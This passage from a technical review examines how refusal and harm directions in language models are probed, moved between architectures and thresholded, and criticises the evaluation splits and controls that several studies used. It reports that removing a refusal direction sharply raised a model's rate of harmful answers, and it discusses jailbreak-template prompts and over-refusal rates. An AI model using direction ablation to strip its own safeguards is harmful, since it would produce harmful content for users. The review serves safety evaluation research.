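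The best token for reading the activations also depended on which dataset was left out of fitting. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Fomin's classifier was 65% accurate at the last template token and 43% at the last token of the user's message. On a set of emails with hidden instructions, it was 29% accurate at the last template token and 71% at the last message token. This fits the finding that refusal forms over the template, if Llama was about to refuse the HarmBench requests but not the emails.

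Fitting data that leaves out one harm category still contains the dataset's style, because the remaining categories share it. If a whole dataset is left out instead, the remaining data may still cover every kind of harm. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) points out that no single split is right for every purpose. For a claim about harm categories, the safest test prompts come from a new category in a new dataset.

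### Carrying a probe to another architecture

All the models discussed so far are transformers. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested whether a harm probe from a transformer also works in Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model. Such a model has no attention and carries information between tokens in a state that it updates at each token.

Unlike a base model and its distilled version, Llama and Falcon-Mamba don't share coordinates, so Bosco and Srinivasan ran both models on the same prompts and looked for the rotation $R$ that best matched their activations:

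$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert R X_s - X_t \rVert$$

The columns of $X_s$ and $X_t$ are the source and target models' activations for the same prompts, and the condition on $R$ means it preserves lengths and angles. The researchers rotated the source model's probe and used it to score prompts in Falcon-Mamba. As a control, they fitted another rotation after shuffling the pairs, which matched each prompt's activation in one model with a different prompt's activation in the other.

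They left out each of XSTest's eight categories in turn and fitted both the probes and the rotation on the other seven. Probes from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each averaged an AUROC of 0.95 in Falcon-Mamba, the same as Falcon-Mamba's own probe. The transferred probes beat the shuffled control in all 16 tests. On BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 harm categories, the Llama probe reached an AUROC of 1.00, against 0.51 for the control, and beat the control in every category.

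These are harmfulness directions in this report's terms. The probes predicted Bosco and Srinivasan's labels of the prompts as harmful or benign, not actual refusals, and they used activations averaged over the prompt rather than taken from a position at its end.

The result is good evidence that the two models arrange the same prompts in similar ways. It is weaker evidence that they share a representation of harm specifically, because a correct rotation should let a probe for anything both models represent, including prompt length, transfer from one model to the other. The prompts used to fit the rotation also included both harmful and harmless ones. A rotation in thousands of dimensions can map any direction onto any other, so the fit may simply have aligned the two models' harm directions.

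Bosco and Srinivasan argue against this possibility because the rotated probe did well and badly on the same categories as Falcon-Mamba's own probe, with a correlation of 0.99. But a rotation that had found Falcon-Mamba's own harm direction would produce the same pattern. A better control would be to shuffle pairs only within the harmful and harmless groups, or to fit the rotation on text unrelated to harm.

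In a causal test of the rotation, removing the refusal direction carried over from Llama raised Falcon-Mamba's rate of harmful answers from 10.5% to 44.0%, compared with 41.5% after removing its own direction and 9.0% after removing a random one. The rotated direction had a cosine of 0.998 with Falcon-Mamba's own, so removing either one was almost the same intervention. The results show that a direction of this kind controls refusal outside transformers too, but add little to the evidence that the models share it.

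### Scores at the ceiling

An AUROC of 1.00 looks like the strongest possible result, but it may only mean that the test was easy. Bosco and Srinivasan compared a direction carried over from Llama with one fitted on Falcon-Mamba alone, giving each method the same small number of labelled prompts from Falcon-Mamba. With only four labels, both methods scored 1.00 on familiar kinds of prompt. On an XSTest category that neither had seen, they scored much lower:

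| Labelled prompts | AUROC, direction carried over from Llama | AUROC, direction fitted on Falcon-Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

If four examples are enough for a perfect score, many directions will get one, including directions that mostly represent topic or wording. The 1.00 on BeaverTails is therefore weak evidence of which property the probe detects. The comparison with the shuffled control is still useful, because the control could also have scored 1.00 but scored lower.

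The test is harder when harmful and harmless prompts have similar wording. Bosco and Srinivasan built pairs of such prompts, modelled on XSTest, with the same templates and similar lengths. A probe limited to surface features had an AUROC of 0.54 on these pairs, close to guessing, while a harm probe trained on Falcon-Mamba's activations reached 0.99. The harm probe must therefore use more than sentence form, but it could still rely on the words that name the action, which differ within each pair.

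When whole XSTest categories were left out of fitting, scores on discrimination fell well below the ceiling, with an AUROC of 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own probe and 0.75 for the one carried over from Llama. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions for hate and harassment differed noticeably from those for other harms. XSTest is a harder test than BeaverTails, but several of its categories, such as homonyms and figurative language, are ways a prompt can mislead rather than kinds of harm. The BeaverTails test does leave out true harm categories, but it is too easy.

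### A separate threshold for each model

A direction can rank prompts well and still be useless if its threshold is wrong, as in the two-dimensional example at the start of this report. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) computed refusal directions for five models that handle Arabic, including two built mainly for it (Fanar and ALLaM). They fitted each direction on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, set its threshold on 512 others, and tested it on AraSafe, a set of 12,077 prompts written by people.

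| Model | Threshold | AUROC | Harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 9B | 61.6 | 0.909 | 82.4% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.951 | 93.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 11.4 | 0.940 | 86.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.5 | 0.955 | 83.3% | 6.4% |
| ALLaM 7B | 2.2 | 0.956 | 95.0% | 27.5% |

The ranking is good in every model, yet Fanar's threshold is about 160 times Llama's. A score is a distance along the direction, so it depends on how large the model's activations are at the chosen layer and on where prompts in general lie. If a second model's scores are $s' = as + b$ with $a > 0$, every prompt keeps its rank and the AUROC stays the same, but the threshold moves from $\tau$ to

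$$\tau' = a\tau + b$$

Even the ratio of two thresholds means little, because $b$ can change it by any amount. Researchers could put the models' scores on a common scale by subtracting each model's average harmless score and dividing by the spread, but they would have to run prompts through each model.

Giving each model its own threshold doesn't guarantee similar errors. Qwen 2.5 7B and ALLaM have almost identical AUROCs, yet ALLaM's threshold flags more than four times as many benign prompts. Because AraSafe contains nearly nine benign prompts for every harmful one, about 40% of the prompts flagged in Qwen 2.5 7B are benign, compared with 71% in ALLaM.

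The AUROCs measure how well the directions separate harmful prompts from benign ones, so they don't measure how well the directions predict refusal. Without further training, Fanar refused 28.8% of AraSafe's benign prompts, while its direction flagged only 16.5%. If the direction came from that version of the model, at least 12% of the benign prompts were refused but not flagged.

AraSafe is mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, so the thresholds may not work for other forms of Arabic. On a smaller set of prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 88.6% of harmful requests in Modern Standard Arabic but only 30.0% in Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters. Zbib and colleagues did not report direction scores for Arabizi, but the tests on translated prompts suggest that it would need its own threshold even if the scores still ranked prompts correctly.

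Changing the threshold can't correct every error. The kind of harm classifier that Wang and colleagues tested in *False Sense of Security* missed most harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets and also wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss even more harmful prompts, and lowering it would do the opposite.

A prompt's format can cause the same problem. When Bosco and Srinivasan trained detectors on plain prompts, those for Llama and Mistral flagged every benign prompt placed inside a jailbreak template. After the researchers added such prompts to the training data as benign examples, the false alarms disappeared and the detectors still caught all the harmful requests in the same templates.

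### What the prompt's text already predicts

A probe may do well because the outcome can be predicted from the prompt alone. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) measured how much the activations add to that prediction. Kazei gave small chat models 784 factual questions, many of them about events after the models' training data ended. When a model can't answer a question correctly, it either refuses or confabulates, meaning it confidently gives a wrong answer. Kazei's probes predicted which it would do from activations at the last token before the reply, and a judge model labelled the actual replies.

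For comparison, Kazei built four predictors with no access to the activations. The simplest counted words, giving more weight to rare ones. Others used features such as the question's length and any year it mentioned, and some also used its subject and expected difficulty. The probe's contribution is its accuracy minus the best predictor's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy added by the probe |
|---|---|
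| Qwen3 1.7B | 7.4 percentage points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.3 percentage points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 percentage points |

For Qwen3, the best text-only predictor was the one that used word frequencies. Llama's figure is within the variation between test folds.

The same study also used a probe on Qwen3's activations to tell whether a question was about something after the cutoff. The probe was 98.2% accurate, but the text alone gave 95.2%, mainly because the questions name the year, which shows why the comparison with text is necessary. Qwen3 refused only questions about things after the cutoff, so the date could also have helped predict its refusals. When Kazei used only questions from after the cutoff, the refusal probe's advantage over the text rose to 9.6 points, so the activations carry information beyond the date.

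The probe's advantage over text-only predictors also depends on the questions. Llama refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it failed to answer correctly, so knowing the date was almost enough to predict refusal on these questions. On two collections of general trivia, a probe for Llama's refusals beat the best text-only predictor by 18.4 and 25.4 points.

These margins are probably a little too high, because Kazei picked the probe's best result from 29 layers but the best text-only result from four predictors. Near-identical questions could also fall on both sides of the random splits, though that would help the text-only predictors too. Kazei tested transfer between datasets only for probes that predict whether an answer is correct. Llama's probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while the probes for Qwen3 and Gemma lost all of theirs.

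These refusals concern missing knowledge rather than harm. Son and colleagues found that the two kinds of refusal have fairly similar directions in larger models, but a probe may not improve on word counts by the same amount for both. For harmful requests, word counts already do so well on familiar datasets that activations can add little. Activations could add more on an unfamiliar category, where the words that signalled harm in training may be absent.

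### What a convincing transfer test contains

Bosco and Srinivasan left out whole categories, matched the wording and checked a surface-only probe, but they labeled harm instead of refusal. Kazei used the models' replies but tested the refusal probes only on random splits. A convincing test of a universal refusal direction would use the models' replies along with Bosco and Srinivasan's left-out categories, matched wording and surface-only probe.

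The labels would record whether the model refused or answered each prompt, and every category and language would need enough of both. For example, a model that refuses 98% of 200 fraud requests answers only four, too few for a reliable AUROC. Researchers would need to add borderline requests and use similar wording for the requests the model refuses and those it answers. A separate AUROC for the harmful requests alone would show whether the direction predicts refusal or only detects harm.

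The researchers would fit the direction without any prompts from the category or language under test, and preferably without the dataset those prompts come from. They would also have to fit a text-only predictor with the same prompts left out. If it predicted refusal as well as the direction did, the test wouldn't show that the activations carry information beyond the prompt's wording.

They would also set the threshold before looking at the new group, then report how many refusals the direction missed and how many answered prompts it wrongly flagged. A direction with a high AUROC can still have a high error rate. With 64 labels, the direction that Bosco and Srinivasan carried over from Llama had an AUROC of 0.92 on unseen categories, but when they allowed false alarms on 5% of benign prompts, it still missed 26% of the harmful ones. Small test groups make such rates uncertain. For example,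 five false alarms among 100 answered prompts are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.
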